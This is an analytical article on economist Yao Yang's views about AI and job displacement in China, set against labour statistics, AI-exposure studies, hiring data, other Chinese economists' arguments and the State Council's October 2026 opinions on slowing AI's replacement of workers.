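# Yao Yang on artificial intelligence and job displacement in China

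## Yao Yang and the job market he talks about

Yao Yang (姚洋) is a Chinese economist who works on political economy, political philosophy and the growth of China's open economy. He is professor and dean at the Dishui Lake Advanced Finance Institute, part of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, and a visiting professor at Peking University. From November 2012 to January 2024 he was dean of the National School of Development (NSD), Peking University's economics and policy school. These posts and dates come from the Shanghai institute's profile, *姚洋*, which matches the NSD's page of the same title but doesn't list a start date for his current job.

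Yao earned a first degree in geography and a master's in economics at Peking University, then a doctorate in development economics at the University of Wisconsin in 1996. Labour is one of several subjects he researches. In 2010, he and Ke Zhang asked whether China had passed the Lewis turning point, the stage at which the countryside runs out of spare workers and wages start to rise. He also studied how privatisation affected employment, with Lingwen Huang, and how unions affect workers' welfare in Chinese firms, with Ninghua Zhong. A 2018 paper he wrote with two co-authors deals with labour's share of national income.

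None of the papers on his profile has AI in its title, so anyone looking for his views on AI and jobs has to turn to what he says and writes for the general public. He writes a column for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers worldwide, and has published a hundred or more popular articles in outlets such as *People's Daily* and *Southern Weekly*. He also gives interviews, including one to the business magazine *Caijing* that SUFE-DAFI, his Shanghai institute, reported in his first month as dean. He belongs to the China Economist 50 Forum, chairs the supervisory committee of the think tank CF40, and is listed as a speaker at the Festival dell'Economia, an economics festival in Italy, on its page *Yang Yao* (2026). An interview answer is weaker evidence than a paper because it usually comes without data or method, and AI changes so fast that the answer can be out of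 date within months.

### The labour market in figures

China's Ministry of Education expected about 12.7 million students to leave universities and colleges in 2026, roughly half a million more than the year before. Chan and Fu (2026), in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, put urban unemployment at around 5% and the rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, at roughly three times that.

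In its monthly survey, the National Bureau of Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, have looked for some in the past three months and could start within two weeks. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. So a graduate who delivers meals a few hours a week while hoping for an office job is employed, and one who has stopped looking for work to study for the civil service examination is outside the labour force. The youth unemployment rate is a share of the young people who are working or looking for work, not of all young people.

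The bureau also changed the series. Until mid-2023 it included students who were looking for work, and the rate reached 21.3% that June. The bureau then suspended publication and resumed in January 2024 with a series that excludes students, starting at 14.9% for December 2023. Because the two series count different people, the drop between those figures is not evidence of an improvement.

According to the bureau, just under half of all workers were in services at the end of 2024, just under three in ten were in industry and construction, and the rest, somewhat more than a fifth, were in farming. These industry figures do not separate white-collar work (office and professional jobs) from blue-collar work (manual jobs in factories, building, transport and services), since a bank analyst and a courier are both in services. In *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*, Guo Jinhui (2026) reports figures from Yang Zhiming,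 a former vice-minister of human resources, that give some sense of the size of the manual workforce. Yang counts 85 million people in delivery, ride-hailing, platform, technical and household services in 2025, and expects 90 million within the current five-year plan. He puts the number of workers with recognised trade skills at 220 million, about a third of them highly skilled.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of AI. The closest available to a running measure of job loss is a proxy used by the labour economist Cai Fang. In *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”*, Cai (2026) subtracts the annual net rise in urban employment from the gross number of new urban jobs the government reports each year, and uses the difference as a proxy for jobs destroyed. He finds that gross job creation has been fairly steady for over a decade, while destruction has grown and the net gain has shrunk. But a closed factory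 or a bankrupt property developer increases that difference just as an automated call centre does, and Cai himself sees no marked employment shock from AI in China so far.

### Exposure, substitution and job creation

Much of the argument about AI and work turns on three terms that are easy to run together. *AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Researchers build it from the bottom: they break the occupation into tasks, judge for each one whether AI could handle it, and add up the judgements. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) describe the method in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review of the research on AI and inequality. (Both work at Yao's former school, which is no evidence that he shares their views.)

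Exposure measures what is technically possible. A high score does not necessarily lead to dismissals, because a firm must still find the technology worth buying and reorganize its work around it. Occupations with the same average exposure may also fare differently, depending on how that exposure is spread across tasks. Li and Wang cite a 2025 model by Hampole and colleagues in which demand for an occupation falls as its average exposure rises, but falls less if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can then shift their hours to the others.

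The *substitution effect* is the fall in demand for labour when a machine or program takes over people's tasks. The *job creation effect* is the rise in demand for labour from cheaper output, growing sales and new tasks. Guo's article summarises a paper by Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo that splits the job creation effect into three parts: more efficient firms may hire more workers, lower prices bring in more customers, and AI creates new occupations. The two scholars report that most researchers are pessimistic about the short run and optimistic about the long run.

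A model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Li and Wang set out, puts the contest between the two effects into a single line. Imagine all the tasks in an economy along a scale from N − 1 to N, with the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage at the top. Machines do everything below a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplified version, labour's share of national income is then

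labour share = N − I.

If N is 1 and I is 0.4, labour gets 60% of income. If automation raises I to 0.5, labour's share falls to 50%. If new tasks for people then raise N to 1.1, the share returns to 60%. Labour's share therefore depends on whether N or I rises faster, and in the model N won't necessarily keep up. These figures are shares of income, so the number of people employed would have to be calculated differently.

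A hypothetical company that subtitles television dramas has 100 translators, and each episode takes ten hours of work. If AI does four of those hours, six remain, so each translator can finish about 67% more episodes. The company then needs 60 translators if it sells the same number of episodes, and 78 if it sells 30% more. All 100 keep their jobs only if sales grow by about 67%.

More generally, if AI takes over a share *a* of the working time needed for each unit of output, sales must grow by *a*/(1 − *a*) to keep employment unchanged. The required growth rises faster than the share. It is 25% when AI takes over a fifth of the time, 67% at two-fifths, and 150% at three-fifths.

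Such growth would come mostly from lower prices. Suppose wages are the company's only cost, the AI is free, and customers get the whole saving. The price of an episode then falls by 40%, and the company has to sell 67% more episodes to bring in the same revenue as before. Under these assumptions, the jobs survive only if customers' total spending doesn't fall. That is conceivable for dramas with untapped foreign audiences, but harder to imagine for something like a company's annual audit, since a lower price wouldn't lead the company to buy a second one.

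The example leaves out a lot, including some factors that soften the result. One is the time people spend checking what AI produces, which Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, calls a "verification tax", as Zhang Junbin (2026) reports in *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期*. If checking takes back one of the four hours saved, output per translator rises by 43% instead of 67%, so sales need to grow less to preserve jobs. Ernst also says that software engineers may spend only a third of their time writing code, and much of the rest in meetings and planning. If AI saved 40% of their coding time and nothing else, it would save about 13% of their working day.

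The example leaves out new tasks too. *国务院部署应对AI替岗* (*Beijing News*, 2026) describes a customer service agent at the online retailer JD.com who, after nearly ten years of answering customers, now trains the company's AI to answer them. The example also holds wages fixed, an assumption that favors the workers. A part-time translator in Chengdu told Chan and Fu that pay in his trade had fallen by more than half over the years. Some of the adjustment may therefore come through lower pay, which a count of jobs doesn't measure.

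Timing may matter most for graduates. The invented company could go from 100 translators to 60 in about five years without dismissing anyone, if a tenth of the staff left each year and it hired no replacements. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told the *Beijing News* that companies may adjust by freezing recruitment or adding fewer posts. Entry-level hiring, the recruitment of people with little or no experience, can therefore shrink well before layoffs appear.

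### The October 2026 opinions

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published opinions on adapting to AI and building what it calls an employment-friendly mode of development. The phrase was already in the national employment plan for 2026–2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), whose minimum requirement is to avoid mass unemployment. The opinions are instructions to ministries and provincial governments, not a statute. The full text, credited to the government's website under the title *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), contains 18 tasks in six areas.

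| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Job creation | AI jobs in new fields; support for small and medium-sized firms; new forms of start-up; new occupations and standards for them |
| Employment-friendly upgrading | Joint work by people and machines in traditional industries; slowing AI's replacement of workers; assessing the employment risk of AI projects |
| Skills | Educating AI specialists; a dedicated AI training programme |
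| Employment services | AI in carrying out employment policy; better job-matching; more help for workers who must change jobs |
| Rights and social insurance | Labour rights where people work alongside AI; cover for flexible and platform workers; income distribution |
| Monitoring and response | Early warning; research on AI's effects on employment; contingency plans |

Most of this promotes AI, but the sixth task drew attention because in it the government sets out to slow the substitution effect. AI should go first to jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. Officials are to be cautious about the scope, force and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. The General Office also encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move into other work.

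Zhang, writing in *China Youth Daily*, says the opinions are meant to prepare workers earlier and denies that they are meant to slow the technology. That is hard to reconcile with the passage on labour-intensive industries, which is about pace. The passage also seems to exclude much of the office work that graduates hope for, since "labour-intensive" suggests assembly lines and perhaps call centres.

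The buffer period is still mostly an idea. The *Beijing News* notes that the General Office has set neither a national length nor a level of pay for it. Under existing labour law, an employer that dismisses someone on certain listed grounds must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's wages, and bringing in AI is not in itself one of those grounds. The newspaper gives an example close to the invented one above. A graduate in Japanese checked AI-translated subtitles for a company exporting short dramas, until the company handed the checking to AI as well. She negotiated one month to look for other work while still employed, and nothing in the opinions would have entitled her to more.

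The seventh task, risk assessment, is also loosely defined. When an AI project needs market-access approval and could seriously affect employment, reviewers are to assess that risk at the same time. In other cases, assessment depends on local circumstances. The General Office has not named any industries or set a threshold for a serious impact, so much is left to the provinces. Jiangsu moved first, in September, when it proposed exploring minimum levels of human participation in labour-intensive industries, without setting any figures. It also ordered a survey of AI's effects on employment. The seventeenth task in the opinions likewise calls for a special survey to track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how the demand for skills is changing.

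## Yao Yang's views on AI, jobs and graduates

On 4 September 2026, seven weeks before the General Office published its opinions, Sina Finance released an interview with Yao titled *AI会抢走工作吗？姚洋给出判断* ("Will AI take away jobs? Yao Yang gives his verdict"). The financial news site JRJ confirms, in an item on his appearance in the same interview series, that the guest is the Shanghai dean. Sina labels its written summary of the interview as AI-generated, so the summary is at best a guide to his position, not his wording.

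Despite the title, the summary is about wealth and market power. Yao rejects the common fears that AI will concentrate wealth further and that a handful of companies with large models will monopolise the world market. On wealth, he argues that private ownership of land led to extreme concentration in agrarian societies, but that technical progress since the industrial revolution has widened the division of labour, given ordinary people more ways to take part in the economy, and pushed society towards equality.

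This argument is about inequality and supports optimism about jobs only indirectly. A wider division of labour means more kinds of work, which is the new-task part of the job creation effect, or a rise in N in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. But the comparison with earlier machines holds only if people do most of the new work. If AI can learn a new task about as quickly as a person can, the division of labour could keep widening without creating many jobs. The comparison also covers a couple of centuries, so it is little help to new graduates who need jobs within months.

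Yao responds to the second fear by arguing that the model industry is still fiercely competitive. New technologies and approaches keep appearing, and cheap open-source models from China have changed the competition worldwide. He also considers it unrealistic to preserve a technological lead by restricting Chinese models.

He may well be right about monopoly, but that would tell us little about how workers will fare. Competition keeps AI cheap, which stops a few developers from taking all the gains but also gives every employer a stronger reason to replace staff with AI. The subtitling company above gets its AI free and can still end up with more translators than it needs.

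An earlier interview dealt more directly with graduates' worries. On 3 March 2025, China Daily's *AI 'stealing jobs'?* (2025) introduced a video conversation with Yao in the series Dialogues with Thinkers. The topics were which jobs are at risk, whether white-collar jobs are safe, how humanities majors can survive the technological revolution, and how universities and companies can work together to adapt. The written introduction gives only the questions, so it doesn't show whether Yao thinks white-collar jobs are safe.

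Neither text contains an estimate from him of the number of jobs lost, a date, a ranking of office and manual work by risk, or a view on whether automation will make up for China's ageing workforce. The texts also contain no evidence that he changed his mind between 2025 and 2026.

### His schooling proposals

Yao's ideas about education are clearer, though he did not originally present them as a response to AI. BiMBA's *Yao Yang* (2021), the NSD business school's summary of an interview he gave while dean, sets out a plan for ten years of compulsory schooling. Children would spend five years in primary school and five in a combined junior and senior high school. Officials would assign pupils to middle schools at random, and every pupil would be guaranteed a place in senior high. Parents could not choose schools, and the "super middle schools" that specialise in high exam scores would disappear.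 Yao thought ten years would be enough preparation for most universities, with an optional extra year for more demanding courses. He proposed ten years as a cheaper alternative in case the state could not pay for twelve.

The plan would end vocational streaming, which divides pupils between academic and vocational upper secondary schools at about age 15. Yao criticised proposals to send almost half of junior high graduates to vocational schools. He argued that every child of 14 or 15 wants to go on developing, and that pupils should choose between a vocational school and a university when they finish senior high and are more mature. He did not oppose vocational education itself, and expected later selection to produce better-qualified vocational graduates, whom Chinese industry would need as its production became more advanced.

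His maturity argument supports twelve years of schooling much better than it supports the ten-year plan. Chinese children normally start school at six and finish junior high at about 15. Under the ten-year plan they would finish senior high at about 16, so the choice would come only a year later. Twelve years of schooling would move it to about 18. In a February 2026 interview, Yao called for twelve years for everyone by 2035.

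Researchers also disagree about streaming. A 2025 study by Tian Zhilei and colleagues challenges common criticisms of it. Yao's 2021 argument, as BiMBA summarises it, concerns what teenagers want and when they are ready to choose. It does not compare how streamed and unstreamed pupils fare later, which is the evidence one would want before deciding the matter.

In 2021, Yao justified his plan by citing exam pressure, parents' anxiety, and the loss of creativity to homework in a country that wants an economy built on innovation. He did not cite AI. One could now argue that a longer general education helps people adapt when technology changes their work, but that was not his argument for the plan.

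In 2021 Yao also proposed that universities admit more students and give less weight to the entrance examination, so that pupils could develop other talents. This proposal looks more problematic now, because a larger intake eventually means more graduates looking for professional work. If companies are cutting entry-level hiring because of AI, those graduates will face more competition for jobs, unless the division of labour widens quickly enough to create other work for them.

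## How his views compare with other Chinese economists' and with the data

### Who is hit first?

Yao has told graduates to prepare for AI, but he hasn't ranked the jobs at risk. CGTN's *Peking University professor offers career advice for youth* (2024) lists four suggestions he made to graduates born after 2000: reconciling with history, taking a broader view of possible careers, continuously learning skills that AI cannot replace, and freelancing. Other economists have tried to work out which skills AI will replace, and most start with office work.

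*Large language models at work in China's labor market* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) scores 1,606 occupations from China's official occupational dictionary. The researchers gave each occupation's description, in Chinese, to three language models (GPT-4 and the Chinese models GLM and InternLM) and asked whether a worker with a ChatGPT-like tool could do the work in half the time at the same quality. The answers fell into four categories, worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 points. Each model rated each occupation eight times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

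The models' scores often differed. GLM's averaged 0.44, GPT-4's 0.24 and InternLM's 0.18, and for single occupations the correlation between any two models was below 0.3. The scores agreed better across 63 broader groups of occupations, where they also had a correlation of 0.65 with human experts' scores. The results are therefore a better guide to broad groups than to any one job. The levels are also out of date because the models are from 2023 and AI has improved a great deal since, though the ranking of occupations may have changed less.

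Exposure rose with pay and with the experience premium, meaning how steeply pay in an occupation climbs as workers gain experience. Teachers, finance professionals and people in publishing and the press were near the top, while farming, mining, manufacturing and construction scored low. Chen and colleagues found the highest exposure in non-routine analytical work, whereas earlier computers mostly took over routine work that a programmer could spell out as rules.

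Zhang Dandan, a labour economist and vice-dean of the NSD, has a similar list. In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (2025), she puts accountants, auditors, editors, sales engineers and programmers among the most exposed occupations, and cleaners, porters, restaurant chefs and dishwashers among the least. Her team's earlier study of over a million recruitment records from January 2018 to April 2023 found much the same split, according to Peking University. But she explains the split differently, saying in Hou (2025), *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge*, that AI is best at repetitive, rules-based tasks and that mid-skill jobs are the most vulnerable. This is hard to reconcile with a ranking in which non-routine analysis and high pay are associated with high exposure.

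Cai Fang's account may reconcile them. In a June 2026 article, translated as *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), he argues that AI has reached roughly the average human level in many office tasks and will gradually reach the level of the most expert. If so, mid-skill jobs will go first, and the high scores of well-paid occupations indicate a later risk.

Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, also thinks AI affects junior office workers most. In October 2026 she told the Bund Summit, an economics and finance conference in Shanghai, that AI was still concentrated in repetitive, predictable support work. She considered the shock not yet very serious and saw no large-scale direct layoffs.

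Exposure scores predict dismissals poorly, partly because firms use AI for much less than it can do. Caixin Global's *The AI job shock is coming* (2026) cites figures from the American AI company Anthropic showing that AI could in theory handle 94% of computing and mathematical work, but people were using it for 33%. Where firms adopt AI, the result depends on which tasks are left for the worker. ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) compares two highly exposed groups, telephone customer service agents and Java developers. A model can take over almost all of an agent's scripts and work orders, but a developer still has to design systems, deal with live faults and coordinate with other parts of the business.

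AI's effects also differ by occupation. According to the commentary in Caixin Global, AI raised retail sales by helping staff but reduced demand for programmers. Li and Wang conclude that researchers need better measures of what firms actually adopt.

Cleaners and builders are relatively safe from language models, but Cai expects robots equipped with AI to displace manual workers on a large scale too. The evidence on older industrial robots is mixed. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) followed Chinese households over time and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots lowered employment by 7% and hourly earnings by 8%. Qi Xiulin, Zhang Tian and Xu Wei used surveys of migrants from 2013 to 2018 and found that robots raised migrant workers' employment, because output grew and because firms split complex jobs into parts that migrants could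 do. The two results concern different groups of workers, and the migrant surveys may have missed people who lost a job and went home.

### Is AI behind graduates' difficulties?

In his recorded statements, Yao doesn't estimate how much of graduates' trouble is due to AI. Zhang Dandan says in Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that companies prefer to freeze or reduce outside recruitment and keep the staff they have. Where small layoffs did happen, many of the workers soon found other jobs, and overall unemployment stayed stable. The subtitling company in the earlier example shrank in the same way.

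Zhang also worked with Li Qiang of the recruitment company Zhaopin to compare the job market before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, Zhang and Li (2025) found that more people applied for highly exposed jobs such as data analysis and content creation, while employers replied to a smaller share of applicants. This doesn't prove that there were fewer jobs, even though it feels that way to applicants. If an employer answers 20 of 100 applicants one year and 20 of 200 the next, the reply rate halves even if the number of jobs stays the same.

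Researchers at ShanghaiTech University came closer to measuring job openings directly. They collected 743 million recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026, removed duplicates, and had the language model GPT-5.5 score the tasks in the remaining 116 million job descriptions. They then compared demand in occupations exposed to AI with demand in on-site jobs that AI hardly affects, using September to December 2023 as the baseline. They attribute the shortfall in the exposed occupations to AI.

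| Period | Gap in current hiring | Cumulative gap | Cumulative missing openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.94 million |
| 2025 | 30.1% | 10.1% | 9.05 million |
| 2026, to April | 16.9% | 15.1% | 13.59 million |

(The two percentage columns have different bases. The cumulative figures all work out at a base of about 90 million openings.)

Hiring fell most for newcomers. The researchers calculated how sharply hiring dropped as exposure rose, with a more negative number meaning a sharper drop. The figure was −0.25 for people with one to three years' experience and −0.05 for those with five to ten. It was −0.31 for jobs paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan, while hiring for jobs paying above 12,000 yuan grew with exposure. This fits what Zhang and Jiang report. It is also compatible with Chen and colleagues' ranking, because a well-paid occupation can be highly exposed while its junior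 members lose work and its senior members gain.

The missing openings are a shortfall relative to other occupations, and the ShanghaiTech researchers stress that they are not lost jobs. The estimate comes from online data that cover manual work and county-level areas poorly. The 13.59 million openings cannot be compared directly with the 12.7 million graduates of 2026, because they build up over more than two years and include posts for experienced workers.

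The comparison group is a bigger problem, because the method works only if office and on-site hiring would have moved together without AI. If the slowdown hit banks, property firms and internet companies harder than hospitals and haulage, it caused part of the gap. The researchers' own correlations are consistent with this. An occupation's share of hiring fell with its AI exposure (−0.47), but it rose at least as strongly with the need for craft skill (+0.55) and physical presence (+0.53). Hiring therefore shifted away from desk work, and AI is one possible explanation. The slowdown may also help explain the 2025 peak. In some industries firms cut more than AI could have taken over, which the researchers attribute to panic, but a slump in office work would produce much the same pattern.

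Carol Yang reports in *AI 'collusion' forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots* that Ekkehard Ernst of the International Labour Organization thinks young people's difficulties are mostly related to the slowdown, though he accepts that AI is affecting software engineering and entry-level roles. He worries more that algorithms could quietly push down wages. He also points out that China's unemployment rates, 16.1% for ages 16 to 24 and 7.2% for ages 25 to 29, are not exceptional, since some European countries have youth rates above 20%. This comparison helps in judging the size of the problem, but not its cause.

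The timing supports him better. Youth unemployment was already 14.9% in December 2023, at the end of the ShanghaiTech baseline period, when the AI gap was set to zero. Ernst's 16.1% comes from the same official series. The two figures are for different months and the rate is seasonal, but most of the problem predates the hiring losses that the Shanghai researchers attribute to AI. So Ernst is probably right about the overall level, and Zhang is probably right about which openings are disappearing. AI may also have kept the rate from falling.

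Mo Rong, a member of China's top political advisory body, instead blames a mismatch between graduates' skills and what employers want. Zhang and Li found a mismatch of education or subject in roughly 40% to 45% of applications, and trace the worsening trend to universities and the economy developing at different speeds. The mismatch eased in occupations highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared, so AI is unlikely to be the cause. Zhang and Li's explanation raises doubts about Yao's 2021 proposal that universities admit more students.

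His case for letting pupils choose a trade later has some indirect support. Research from ShanghaiTech University finds that enrolment in different subjects follows the current job market but is almost unrelated to the market four years later, when the students graduate. A 15-year-old choosing a vocational track has to make a similar guess about future demand. The same data also show growing demand for hands-on work, which is an argument for good vocational training, though not for starting it at 15.

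### Will new jobs come in time?

Yao's optimism rests on the history of machines widening the division of labour. Researchers at ShanghaiTech University report the opposite in job advertisements from the past few years. Very few new job titles appeared between 2023 and 2026, while specialists' tasks, such as data analysis and first drafts, spread into the jobs of salespeople and production staff. The researchers' explanation starts with Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker did one step because switching between tasks wastes human attention. AI can switch with almost no such loss, so one person using it can handle a whole chain of tasks, and the division of labour among people shrinks. A few years of advertisements can't overturn a two-century trend, but they cover the period in which today's graduates have been looking for work.

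Cai Fang finds the same history less reassuring than Yao does. Yicai reports that at the Bund Summit he called the present a "brief quiet period", in which AI's effects are not yet visible in macroeconomic data but are beginning to appear in recruitment. He argues that new technology has tended to destroy jobs before it creates others, and that people overlook the delay when they look back over a long period. He cites Engels' pause, the decades of early industrialisation in Britain when output grew but wages barely rose. That pause falls within the period that Yao describes as a movement towards equality.

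Cai also expects productivity to follow a J-shaped path, in which it may not rise until some time after firms adopt AI. Job losses can start before then, leaving workers with less to spend when new industries need customers. In his June article, Cai adds that a firm saves money at once by replacing workers, while much of the return from creating jobs comes later and goes to society. These problems don't rule out Yao's long-run result, but they make the wait for it longer and more damaging.

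Yao and Cai come closer to open disagreement on monopoly. In the introduction to his book *New Trends in China's Employment* (2026), Cai warns that increasing returns in the digital economy may lead to winner-takes-all markets and monopolies, which could hurt employment. Yao expects companies that build AI models to keep competing. Both could be right, because Cai is writing about the digital economy as a whole.

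Even if enough jobs appear, the people who lost the old ones may not get them. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024), Cai argues that new jobs requiring higher skills usually go to other people, often of another generation. Displaced workers may have to move into less productive industries with lower pay and less formal conditions. He calls this a "reverse Kuznets process", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who saw workers moving into more productive sectors as the normal course of development.

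Cai's proxy for job destruction can't confirm the downward movement, because it counts jobs but doesn't measure their quality. A programmer who becomes a courier may count as one job destroyed and one created, whatever the courier earns. Cai hopes that policy can control job destruction and make job creation dominant again, so that net job growth recovers from its recent decline as quickly as possible.

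Lu Ming, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is more hopeful. In September 2026 he told a forum that AI will replace abilities, not employment or occupations, the *Beijing News* reported. He expects machines to take over the standard parts of a job while people keep the parts that need understanding, communication, empathy or judgement. He calls services humanity's last moat, for reasons of cost as much as technology. Sweeping a floor is frequent and uniform, so a machine can do it cheaply at scale. In a care home or a restaurant, many requests are rare and irregular, and each further ability a machine needs costs more.

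The cost argument is persuasive for care and catering, but less so for services delivered by telephone or text. Occupations can also shrink while their tasks survive. ShanghaiTech University found that 56% of occupations in the most exposed quarter were shrinking much faster than the tasks they consist of, compared with 33% of occupations generally. Zhang reports that employers' demand is rising for professional expertise, management and problem-solving, but falling for communication skills, emotional intelligence and adaptability, which overlap with the abilities Lu is counting on. The fall doesn't prove that AI has mastered those skills, but a graduate who takes Yao's advice to learn what AI cannot replace will get conflicting answers about what that is.

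Xing Ziqiang, Morgan Stanley's chief China economist, spoke at the same forum as Lu and worried about how fast AI will spread. He said steam, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, which gave workers two or three generations to retrain, while AI may take about ten years. He expects experienced professionals to become more productive first, while some entry-level work disappears. Yao doesn't address this difference in speed in his historical argument.

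Jiang's figures for film and television are the best concrete case for job creation. Jiang says employment in traditional film and series production fell from 1.3 million to 700,000 as technology replaced much of the work, while short dramas took on more than a million people. That is a net gain of over 400,000 jobs, which fits Yao's view that technology gives ordinary people new ways to take part in the economy. But Jiang doesn't say how long this took, how many of the 600,000 people who lost jobs found work in short dramas, or what the new jobs pay. Some of the new jobs may not last. In November 2026, Zhang Dandan told a Caixin forum that AI was already affecting programmers and people who work in live-action short dramas.

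Making short dramas is also close to the freelancing Yao recommended, since young people can earn something from them even with an audience of a few thousand. But as Cai said at the Bund Summit, China built its labour protections and social insurance around regular employers. Jiang sees a similar bias in the tax system, which gives firms relief for buying equipment but no stable incentive for hiring people. Until those rules change, a graduate who follows Yao's advice to freelance bears more of the risk alone.
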